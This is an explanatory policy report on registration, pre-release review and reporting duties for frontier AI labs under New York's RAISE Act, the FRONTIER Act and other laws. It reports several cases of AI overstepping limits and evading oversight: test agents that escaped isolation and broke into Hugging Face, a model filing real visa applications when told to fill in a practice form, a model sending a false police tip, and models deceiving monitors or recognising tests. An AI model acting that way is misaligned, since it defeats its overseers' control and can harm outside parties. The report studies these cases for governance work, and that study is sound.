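# Mandatory registration and pre-publication review of AI research labs: what such schemes would require and what they could achieve

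## What are registration and pre-publication review of AI labs?

Registration is a duty to file facts about an organisation with a public authority and keep them current. It does not by itself require anyone's permission. From 1 January 2027, for example, a large AI developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (roughly, one of the biggest general-purpose AI systems) in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state, under section 1428 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

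Pre-publication review involves officials more closely in a lab's work than registration does, because they examine models or research findings before the lab releases them. Review of a model is called pre-release review, and review of research findings, such as an article or a description of a training method, is called paper review.

### From training to release

In this report, an AI lab is an organisation that builds general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. To train a model, the lab's computers run huge amounts of text and other data through a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeatedly adjust them to improve the output. After this main run, the lab trains the model further through fine-tuning on narrower data and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab's software rewards the better attempts.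 Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Legislators have mostly chosen to identify the models they want to regulate by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A lab can estimate this number before training, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which contains section 1428, sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has the same threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many operations, and 10,000 such chips would take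 about four months. Later training counts toward the total, so a lab that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the main run and 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model. The definition covers only models with broad training data and general uses, which excludes a program that only forecasts the weather, whatever its size.

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which must also meet a financial threshold. New York's threshold is revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The federal bill combines a much lower revenue threshold, $50 million over three years, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, so it would cover a young company that spends heavily and sells little.

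Months can pass between the end of training and release. During that time the lab tests the model, and its staff often start using it, which is called internal deployment. (The New York statute calls it "internal use" because it reserves "deploy" for making a model available to outsiders.) Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that labs often run more advanced models in-house than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In Narayan's example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face,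 a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not yet have covered the research model.

Release takes two main forms. A lab can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how people use the model, add safeguards or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can undo an open-weight release, so a review meant to stop one has to happen beforehand. A lab can also sell access first and publish the weights months later. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), publishing the weights of a model already on sale can count as a substantial modification, which creates a new duty to report.

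### What a lab might have to hand over

The word "registration" covers very different demands. New York's disclosure statement identifies a company by its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a much wider scheme, in which developers would confidentially describe each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed that idea into a detailed design, with entries on computing power, hardware, security and test results that a developer would have to check twice a year.

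A scheme may require a lab to do any of four things: identify itself; disclose what it is working on, such as a training run it has planned or begun; report what its systems can now do, usually when they reach a capability milestone; or submit a model or paper for examination. A capability milestone is a defined level of ability or a stand-in for one, such as training compute.

A company can comply fully with one of these requirements and reveal nothing under the others. Officials learn nothing about a training run from a company's address, and they learn little from a planned run about what the finished model will be able to do. Submission is the only requirement under which the lab hands over the model itself, or at least access to it, instead of a description. Officials who have only a description must rely on the lab's honesty and its own tests. With access to the model, they can run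 their own tests, but the lab has to trust the government with a very valuable secret. Hadfield and colleagues left submission out of their proposal, so neither the models nor the training data would go to the registry.

### How strong the duty is

The timing of a reporting duty matters as much as its content. The mildest duty is to report something after it happens. Under the RAISE Act, for example, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has happened.

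Prenotification means telling the authority before an activity starts, without having to wait for consent. The notice period can be very short. New York requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model, so officials may learn of the model only when the public does.

A fixed waiting period gives the authority time to review a planned release. The lab notifies the authority, waits perhaps 30 days, and may then go ahead if nobody has intervened. Licensing reverses that default by forbidding the activity until the authority approves it. When the authority is short of staff, a release under a waiting period goes ahead unexamined, while one that needs a license is delayed.

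Section 1428 is a prenotification scheme. Like a licensing scheme, it forbids work on frontier models without a filing, but officials do not approve or refuse the filing. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed is closer to licensing. They wanted no other substantive requirements at the start, but they would have made it unlawful to use an unregistered model and let the government strike a developer off for deceptive filings, and so take its product off the market. Schemes can also combine registration with approval. McKernon and colleagues cite the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, under which companies register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, but need special authorisation only for substances of high concern.

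The table combines the four duties with the four strengths, using 30 days as an example of a fixed wait.

| | Report afterwards | Report beforehand | Wait a fixed time | Obtain permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who the lab is** | Files its details after starting work | Files, then starts at once | Files, starts 30 days later | Starts only with a licence |
| **What it is working on** | Describes a training run once it is over | Announces the run, then begins | Announces the run, begins 30 days later | Begins only after approval |
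| **What its systems can do** | Reports a new ability after using it in-house | Reports the ability, then uses it | Reports the ability, uses it 30 days later | Uses it only after approval |
| **A model or paper to examine** | Hands it over after release (so not pre-publication review) | Hands it over, then releases | Hands it over, releases 30 days later | Releases only after approval |

The table does not include emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the lab could start that work without permission, and the government would have to justify stopping it.

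### One lab's year

Alder, an imagined lab with offices in Manhattan and revenue of $2 billion a year, illustrates how New York's law would apply in 2027. Before it does any work on frontier models in the state, Alder files a disclosure statement identifying the lab. In March it starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The statute doesn't require labs to announce training runs, so Alder reports nothing when the run begins.

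In July, tests show that the new model can find unknown flaws in common software, and Alder's engineers start using it in-house. Alder must submit a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The summary is a kind of capability report, and it can arrive well after internal use has begun. In September, outside any test, the model deceives the staff who monitor it in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased, and Alder has 72 hours to report the incident. In November, Alder begins selling access to the model and publishes its transparency report online the same morning. In December, its researchers publish a paper on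 how they trained the model, which no official has seen before publication.

Alder could also volunteer to give the government early access to its models. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a framework that would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their release to "trusted partners", as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. Taking part would put Alder in the bottom row.

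Stronger duties would change Alder's schedule. With a compulsory 30-day wait, Alder would have to submit its model by 2 October to launch on 1 November. With licensing, it could launch only once officials approved. If the licence also covered training, Alder would need approval for the March run before even Alder knew what the model could do.

### What supporters claim

Supporters make four claims for schemes like these, all of which still need testing.

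One purpose is to inform officials. Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2023 that policymakers knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals had. New York's legislators made a narrower complaint in the findings of the RAISE Act. They wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. McKernon and colleagues think regular data on models and their training could also help governments estimate when AI will have especially large effects on society. This assumes that the filings are accurate and that the office employs people who can interpret them.

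Accountability requires much less information. A name, an address and a responsible person may be enough, without any technical detail. When a company registers in the ordinary way, it names an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, and McKernon and colleagues note that a legal action begins with the delivery of those papers.

One argument for registration is deterrence. A lab that must describe its work to officials, with penalties for lying, may drop a project it would rather not describe, or at least take more care over it. Hadfield and colleagues put more weight on how a simple duty to register separates companies willing to comply from those that are not, which lets law enforcement look harder at the latter. They also expected most if not all compliance to come from people who mean no harm, which implies that the registry would hold few records of the most worrying projects. The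 warning sign would be a missing entry, which officials can notice only if they already have some other reason to think the project exists.

The last claim is that advance notice gives everyone else time to prepare defences. If software makers and power companies could use Alder's model a few weeks before the public, they could find and repair flaws before attackers got the same tool. The June 2026 order rests on this reasoning. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the order as a voluntary partnership between government, developers and infrastructure providers to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A report on the day of release is nearly useless for this purpose. Advance notice also helps only if a few weeks of work can reduce the danger, which is plausible for software flaws but much less so for, say, help with making a biological weapon.

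### What is in force in December 2026

In the United States, the compulsory requirements come from state disclosure laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Giving the federal government early access to models is voluntary, and the June order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. National registration is only a proposal. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Neither New York's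 RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act would require a lab to wait a fixed time before release, obtain a licence for a model or submit a research paper for review.

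## What would a lab have to register?

### New York's disclosure statement

Under section 1428, as the New York State Senate publishes it, a developer's disclosure statement must list every name under which the company does business, the address of its principal place of business, and the address of each office it has in New York State. A San Francisco lab with a sales office in Albany would list two addresses.

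The ownership rules depend on whether the developer is publicly traded. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, even if the shares are in someone else's name, and anyone who did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50 percent and former owners need not be listed. A lab that went public would therefore report less to New York, and might have no owners to list if its shares were widely held. The likely reason for the difference is that American securities law already requires investors who pass 5 percent of a listed company's voting stock to disclose their holdings.

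The developer also names three contacts, the first of whom must handle inquiries from government. This person doesn't have to be senior or have any say over the models, so a newly hired lawyer would qualify.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the register. It may be able to ask for more than the listed items, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Read broadly, this wording would let the office add questions about data centres or training runs without new legislation. It could also be read to let the office settle only the details of the listed items. The section is not yet in force, so no court has decided which reading is correct.

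A filing lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if the facts change materially or if a frontier model changes owners. The ownership trigger is odd because the filing does not name any models, so an official who receives an early renewal might not be able to tell which model changed owners, or whether one did.

Developers fund the system by paying proportional shares of the cost of administering the whole RAISE Act. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, and add any unpaid share of the costs. The fine for a full year without a filing would be $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the smallest revenue the law covers.

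### The federal version

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, repeats most of this, including the ownership thresholds and the three contacts. Labs would have to list every office in the United States, renew their registration each year and pay a fee that covers only the cost of the register. The fine for breaking these rules would be $10,000 a day, and the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to collect it. The maximum for most other breaches of section 4 is $1 million a day.

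The bill has no equivalent of New York's catch-all phrase. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set the "form and manner" of the filing, but the bill itself fixes the contents, so adding a question about data centres would probably require an amendment.

The bill sorts frontier developers into three tiers, and only the top two would have to register. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish a report with each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. Large developers must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety work continuously. The office that keeps the register could therefore receive incident reports from companies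 that aren't on it. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the bill's targets as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The two size tests would cover different companies. A young lab with $100 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would have to register only in Washington. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue that trained one frontier model for $200 million, and spent little else on AI, would have to register only in New York.

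The federal clause would register a company too late to give notice of its first frontier training run. A company becomes a frontier developer only once it has started training a frontier model. It would then have 90 days to file after first qualifying as large, and a three-month run could be over by then. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could require that model's developer to register.

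The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and as of early September showed no action since the bill's referral to committees in July. One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a markup in September, when a committee would amend the bill and vote on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted new language on containing AI systems. But efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

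A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what the new majority would do about AI.

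If a later Congress did pass the bill, its preemption clause might override New York's form. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the RAISE Act among the clause's targets. The clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. It does not mention registration, so New York could argue that a list of owners and offices falls outside it.

### From models to companies

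Both texts would require companies to register, whereas the original idea was to register models. In their 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a threshold near or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They suggested that the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register. Customers would help enforce the scheme because using an unregistered model would be illegal. A bank buying an AI service, for example, would have a reason to ask the developer for proof of registration.

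In 2024, McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues turned this into a design with about a dozen fields. A developer would report the number of parameters (weights), the computing used in each stage of training, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. It would also outline the model's architecture, hardware, security, test results and functions, and how it monitors the model after release. To limit the work, a developer with a family of similar models would keep entries only for the most capable ones. The fine would be a percentage of annual turnover. At 1 percent, Alder, the imagined lab with $2 billion a year in revenue, would owe $20 million, compared with $365,000 in New York for a year without a filing.

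New York and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors kept only the basic facts about the organisation from that list. The reports that the federal bill requires at release would include some of the rest, such as a model's intended uses and risk assessments. Neither the federal register nor those reports would include the number of parameters, the computing used or the training data. Even a food plant has to state the categories of food it handles when it registers with the US Food and Drug Administration, as McKernon and colleagues mention.

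The 2024 design also has gaps. Developers would have to provide general information about their hardware, but not necessarily its address, and the outline has no field for individual researchers or for what the lab hopes to build next. Developers would register a model before deployment, so officials might not learn of it until long after training had ended.

### Computing sites

To show a lab's computing capacity, a register would need to list the sites that house the chips it uses, because these are usually away from the lab's offices and often belong to another company. A useful entry for each site would give its address, its operator, the combined peak speed of its chips and the share each lab rents. It would also record fast network links to other sites, since a lab can split one training run between several buildings.

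The US government came close to collecting this information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models and computing clusters report their development activities, their cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The proposal would not have required anyone to get permission to train a model. The department had already run a pilot survey and planned to add the requirement to its rules for industrial base surveys, which it uses to question companies in industries that matter for defence.

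The proposal was based on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order's threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations, enough to train a frontier model, in about 12 days. At 40 percent of the peak, which may be more realistic, training would take about 29 days.

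President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term in January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposal. Hadfield and colleagues had suggested that existing law might allow registration to begin without new legislation. The order and the proposal were the closest the country came to trying that.

The proposal covered both developers and the companies that supply their computing power, so officials could have compared two accounts of the same activity. That would have been its main advantage over a form that only the lab fills in. But capacity sets only an upper limit on how much computing a lab has done. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at 40 percent of peak for a year, could complete four training runs of 3 × 10^26 operations or spend the year answering customers' questions. Officials would need usage records to tell which it had done.

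A list of sites would also interest thieves and saboteurs. Large data centres are hard to hide, so their addresses may not be much of a secret, but labs could be keeping secret which buildings they rent and how they guard the weights there. The register would have to keep those details confidential.

### Research staff

New York's three contacts answer the government's questions but may not be responsible for anything the lab does. A register of responsible persons would name the people who can approve a training run above a certain size, those who can let someone copy the weights, and those who sign the risk assessments. British banks have had a similar rule since 2016, and must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. An AI lab might have to list half a dozen people. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this idea, since the annual audit would have to assess how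 a developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for its safety framework, but the register would not include their names.

Of the possible staff entries, the name of the decision-maker looks the most worthwhile. It is short and reveals almost nothing about the research, and officials could use it after an accident to identify who had made the decision.

Background checks serve a different purpose, to keep dangerous things away from people who might steal or misuse them. American laboratories that hold certain pathogens must tell the government who has access, and key individuals undergo checks, as McKernon and colleagues describe. In an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to those pathogens is the model weights. The register would need the name, role and level of access of each person able to copy them, and the date and result of that person's check. Staff change jobs and projects,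 so the list would be out of date long before a two-year renewal. If it leaked, it would also help foreign spies and rival recruiters identify people to target.

Checks work less well for knowledge. A lab can lock up weights, much as a biology laboratory locks up a virus, but a researcher who knows how to train a better model still has that knowledge after leaving. An official also can't learn from a clean record what the person is working on.

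An individual licence would go much further, because the state would decide who may do the research at all. Doctors and lawyers need licences, but their professions have agreed on what a competent member should know. McKernon and colleagues oppose adding licensing to a model register for now because they consider safety tests and standards still immature. That objection seems at least as strong against licensing people. Examiners would have to decide what a safe AI researcher should know before the field has agreed on it, and a licence would show only that its holder had once passed the exam.

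### Research objectives

Suppose a form asked Alder for its research objectives, and Alder wrote "to develop safe and useful AI". Every lab could write the same, and inspectors could find nothing inside the company to disprove it. "To improve our next model's programming" is more specific but still true of most of the industry. A more useful entry would say that from May Alder would use reinforcement learning, with about 3 × 10^25 operations, to reward a model for finding flaws in software, and would at first keep the model in-house. An official could then ask what safeguards were in place, or which software makers ought to know. If inspectors later found that Alder had used ten times as much computing, or a different reward, they could show that the entry was wrong.

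A registry entry starts to be informative roughly when it is specific enough that it could turn out to be false. At that level of detail, it describes a plan with a method, a scale and a date, rather than just an objective. The 2023 executive order took this approach by requesting information from developers about "ongoing or planned activities" in training.

Requiring precise entries has drawbacks, though. The most informative entries would also be the most useful to competitors, and McKernon and colleagues warn that details of training techniques could help less careful groups build models. Research plans also change quickly. If every change required an update, researchers would either spend their time on forms or write entries vague enough to cover anything.

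Officials could get around this by writing the categories themselves. Pathogen laboratories declare which agents they handle from a fixed list, and an AI lab could tick boxes for work on, say, offensive hacking, biological design or the automation of AI research. The form would be quick to fill in and easy to compare between labs. But AI research is harder to categorize than pathogens because its categories overlap. A lab may use the same exercises to test whether a model can hack and to train it to hack. Before the incident in July 2026, OpenAI could have truthfully ticked "tests of hacking ability" without disclosing that the usual safeguards were off.

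Even an honest and precise entry covers only what the lab is trying to build. Hadfield and colleagues point out that large models have emergent capabilities, which nobody can predict from the models' parts.

### Two entries for Alder

The table compares what Alder might file under New York's law with a full form that also covers models, sites, staff and plans. Alder files the full form in February 2027, just before its training run. Corvid, an imagined cloud company, rents out the chips.

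| | New York form | Full form |
|---|---|---|
| **Names and offices** | Alder AI, Inc., trading as Alder; two offices in Manhattan | The same |
| **Owners** | The founder, 40 percent; a pension fund, 15 percent; Corvid, 12 percent; a venture fund that sold its 6 percent in 2025 | The same |
| **People** | A company lawyer and two deputies, as contacts | Also the research head, who approves training runs; the security head, who controls the weights; and 14 staff able to copy them, with the dates and results of their checks |
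| **Models** | Nothing | One on sale, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, with a summary of its test results |
| **Computing sites** | Nothing | One data centre in Ohio, rented whole from Corvid, with a peak of 10^20 operations per second |
| **Planned work** | Nothing | A run of 3 × 10^26 operations from 1 March, a tenth of it reinforcement learning that rewards finding flaws in software |

From the New York form, an official learns whom to call and where to find the company. The filing implies that Alder trains frontier models and earned more than $500 million last year. The ownership list might also interest a competition authority, for example if Corvid were an owner of two rival labs as well. But the official cannot tell whether Alder is training anything now or plans to.

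The official can use the full form to estimate how long training should take. At 40 percent of its peak speed, the Ohio site would need about 87 days for the planned run, so training should end in late May. Even at full speed, it would need 35 days. If Alder announced in March that the run was complete, either the run was smaller than declared or Alder had undeclared chips. The official could ask Corvid, but the ownership entry shows that Corvid holds 12 percent of Alder, so it isn't a neutral source.

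The entry for planned work would let the official ask about the flaw-finding in February, before Alder's tests in July show how good the model is at it. Software makers could use those five months to prepare. But in February neither Alder nor the official would know whether the training would produce a slightly better debugging tool or a model that could break into a power company's computers.

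## Which capability milestones would be reported, and when?

Alder would learn the answer when it tested the finished model. Officials would learn it only if a law required Alder to tell them, and such a law must specify a trigger, the event that makes a report due. Lawmakers and labs have suggested several triggers. The earliest reveal little about what a model can do, and the most informative, a serious incident, may come too late for a report to help.

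### Training compute

A lab can work out its training compute from the actual speed of its chips and the length of the run, or it can use a rule of thumb: six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that rule, a model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in the state laws. (Many models use only some of their weights on each token, and then only those count.)

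The simplest way for a lab to stay below the threshold is to stop training at 0.95 × 10^26 operations. It could also shift some of the computing into generating training data. *California SB 53* (2025) counts later training as well as the original run, but it doesn't mention this use of computing. A lab could train a small model on millions of worked examples from a much larger one, and the small model might gain much of the larger one's skill while staying below the threshold.

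The definition of a frontier developer leaves another gap. In California and New York, the company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. If a company downloads a model that another firm trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 0.2 × 10^26 of its own, the total passes the threshold, but the second company might not count as a frontier developer.

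Training compute is also becoming a less reliable measure of capability. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, and a model can become far more capable when a lab lets it run longer on each problem, which doesn't add to the training total. The definition also excludes specialised models. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill with the same threshold, would have included models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work.

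From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The legislature would have to make any change.

### How well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They proposed it for setting limits, but a perplexity threshold could also determine when a lab must report.

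Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester feeds the model a passage and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens)

If the model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. The score improves smoothly as models get better, and testers don't have to write a harder exam every few months. They do have to adjust for differences in how models split text into tokens.

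Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on the idea. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is probably the most serious, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to find and exploit a flaw in a program without making the model any better at predicting ordinary text. A lab close to a limit could leave its perplexity unchanged and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead.

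Labs normally want high benchmark scores, but a lab trying to avoid a reporting duty would want its model to look worse. It could, for example, make the model less confident in all its predictions, which would raise its perplexity without changing which token it ranked first. Perplexity may be a good way for cooperative labs to compare their main training runs, but a lab could manipulate it fairly easily to avoid reporting.

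### Tests for dangerous abilities

Testing for the ability that worries people is more direct. For example, a lab can ask a model to break into a simulated company network and count how often it succeeds. The state laws require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developers choose the tests and the thresholds. If a developer set its threshold at an 80 percent success rate and its model succeeded 75 percent of the time, it would have no threshold crossing to report.

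The score also depends on how hard the lab tries. A model that succeeds at a task in one attempt out of 20 will score 5 percent if it gets a single attempt, but a patient attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A lab could also get a low score by testing an early version or withholding useful tools. Even when a lab tests honestly, the score can be hard to interpret because some models recognise when they are being tested. Tests also won't reveal an ability that nobody thought to look for.

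A House bill of June 2026, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give a developer seven days to report that a model could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure, or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The seven days would start when the developer knew or reasonably believed that the model had this ability, even if the developer had no plans to release it. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models to cover, using "capability or other thresholds", and could therefore include a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a violation.

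The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer than any of the state laws to setting a true capability milestone. Its weakness is that the developer would decide, at least at first, whether an ability was "material" and the risk serious enough, so two labs with identical test results could reach different conclusions. The bill had a single sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

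### AI that does AI research

Moran's bill has a separate clause for models that can materially accelerate or automate AI research, because such models could shorten the wait for even more capable ones. But the clause covers only models that have shown this ability "when unprompted". A researcher who asks a model to design a better training method has prompted it, so on a literal reading the clause would miss most of the automation labs are doing.

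A law could instead set a threshold for the share of research that AI does, but whether a lab has reached it would depend heavily on what is counted. Infobae reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, 2026). Yet in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. If the threshold were 50 percent, Anthropic would have had to report under the first measure but not the second.

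Outsiders would struggle to check the 26 percent figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A lab near the threshold could also ask an employee to approve each of the model's plans and then count the work as human-led. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest measures that would be harder to get around this way, such as how long models work without human steering and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They also suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research engineering and programming, but warn that both are hard to run reliably and that the best models may be close to the maximum score.

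None of these numbers directly measures how much faster research is going. If experiments have to wait for chips, AI could do most of the work in a lab without speeding up research much.

### Serious incidents

An incident needs no forecast or test score, only a definition. The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
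- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under these definitions, a lab would not have to report that a spy had copied the weights of the world's most capable model unless somebody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control.

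A recent episode shows how much the wording matters. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. Nobody was hurt, and the model doesn't seem to have deceived Anthropic, so the state definitions probably would not cover the episode. The FRONTIER Act might, depending on what counts as "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define.

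Voluntary federal guidance from the same month fits the case better. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also invites labs to share near misses. A White House task force had said a few days earlier that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it was still designing the disclosure process.

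In the other episode, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The deadlines in the state laws start only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so the two months before detection would not have counted. This gives a lab that rarely checks its logs more time to report an incident than a lab that checks them carefully. Large developers must describe how they identify incidents, but no law sets a deadline for finding one.

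Labs also have a reason to write vague reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Moran's bill addresses this by barring courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that filed it, though they could still use evidence obtained independently. The drawback is that an agency that learned of a dangerous ability from a report could respond to the immediate danger but could not use the report to regulate the lab.

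### What the laws require

Once a model passes the compute threshold, the state laws require a report when the lab is releasing a model, an incident happens, or three months pass. None of the three states uses a test score or the share of research done by AI as a trigger.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public report on a new model** | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release |
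| **Critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Summary of risk from internal use** | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary accepts |

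New York's deadlines, set out in the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. Most duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also take effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits follow a year later, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor explains. An earlier federal proposal set the deadline at 15 days, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

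The public report can contain little detail. A smaller frontier developer in any of the three states must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

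Labs may redact trade secrets and security details. The states let labs keep the redacted material for five years without handing it over, but the FRONTIER Act would require labs to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The bill would also let a lab delay the public report if it first released a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary received the report by the time of that release.

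### Models that stay inside the company

None of the four texts counts internal use, or outside access mainly for developing or evaluating the model, as deployment. A lab's own staff can therefore use a model for years without triggering a public report.

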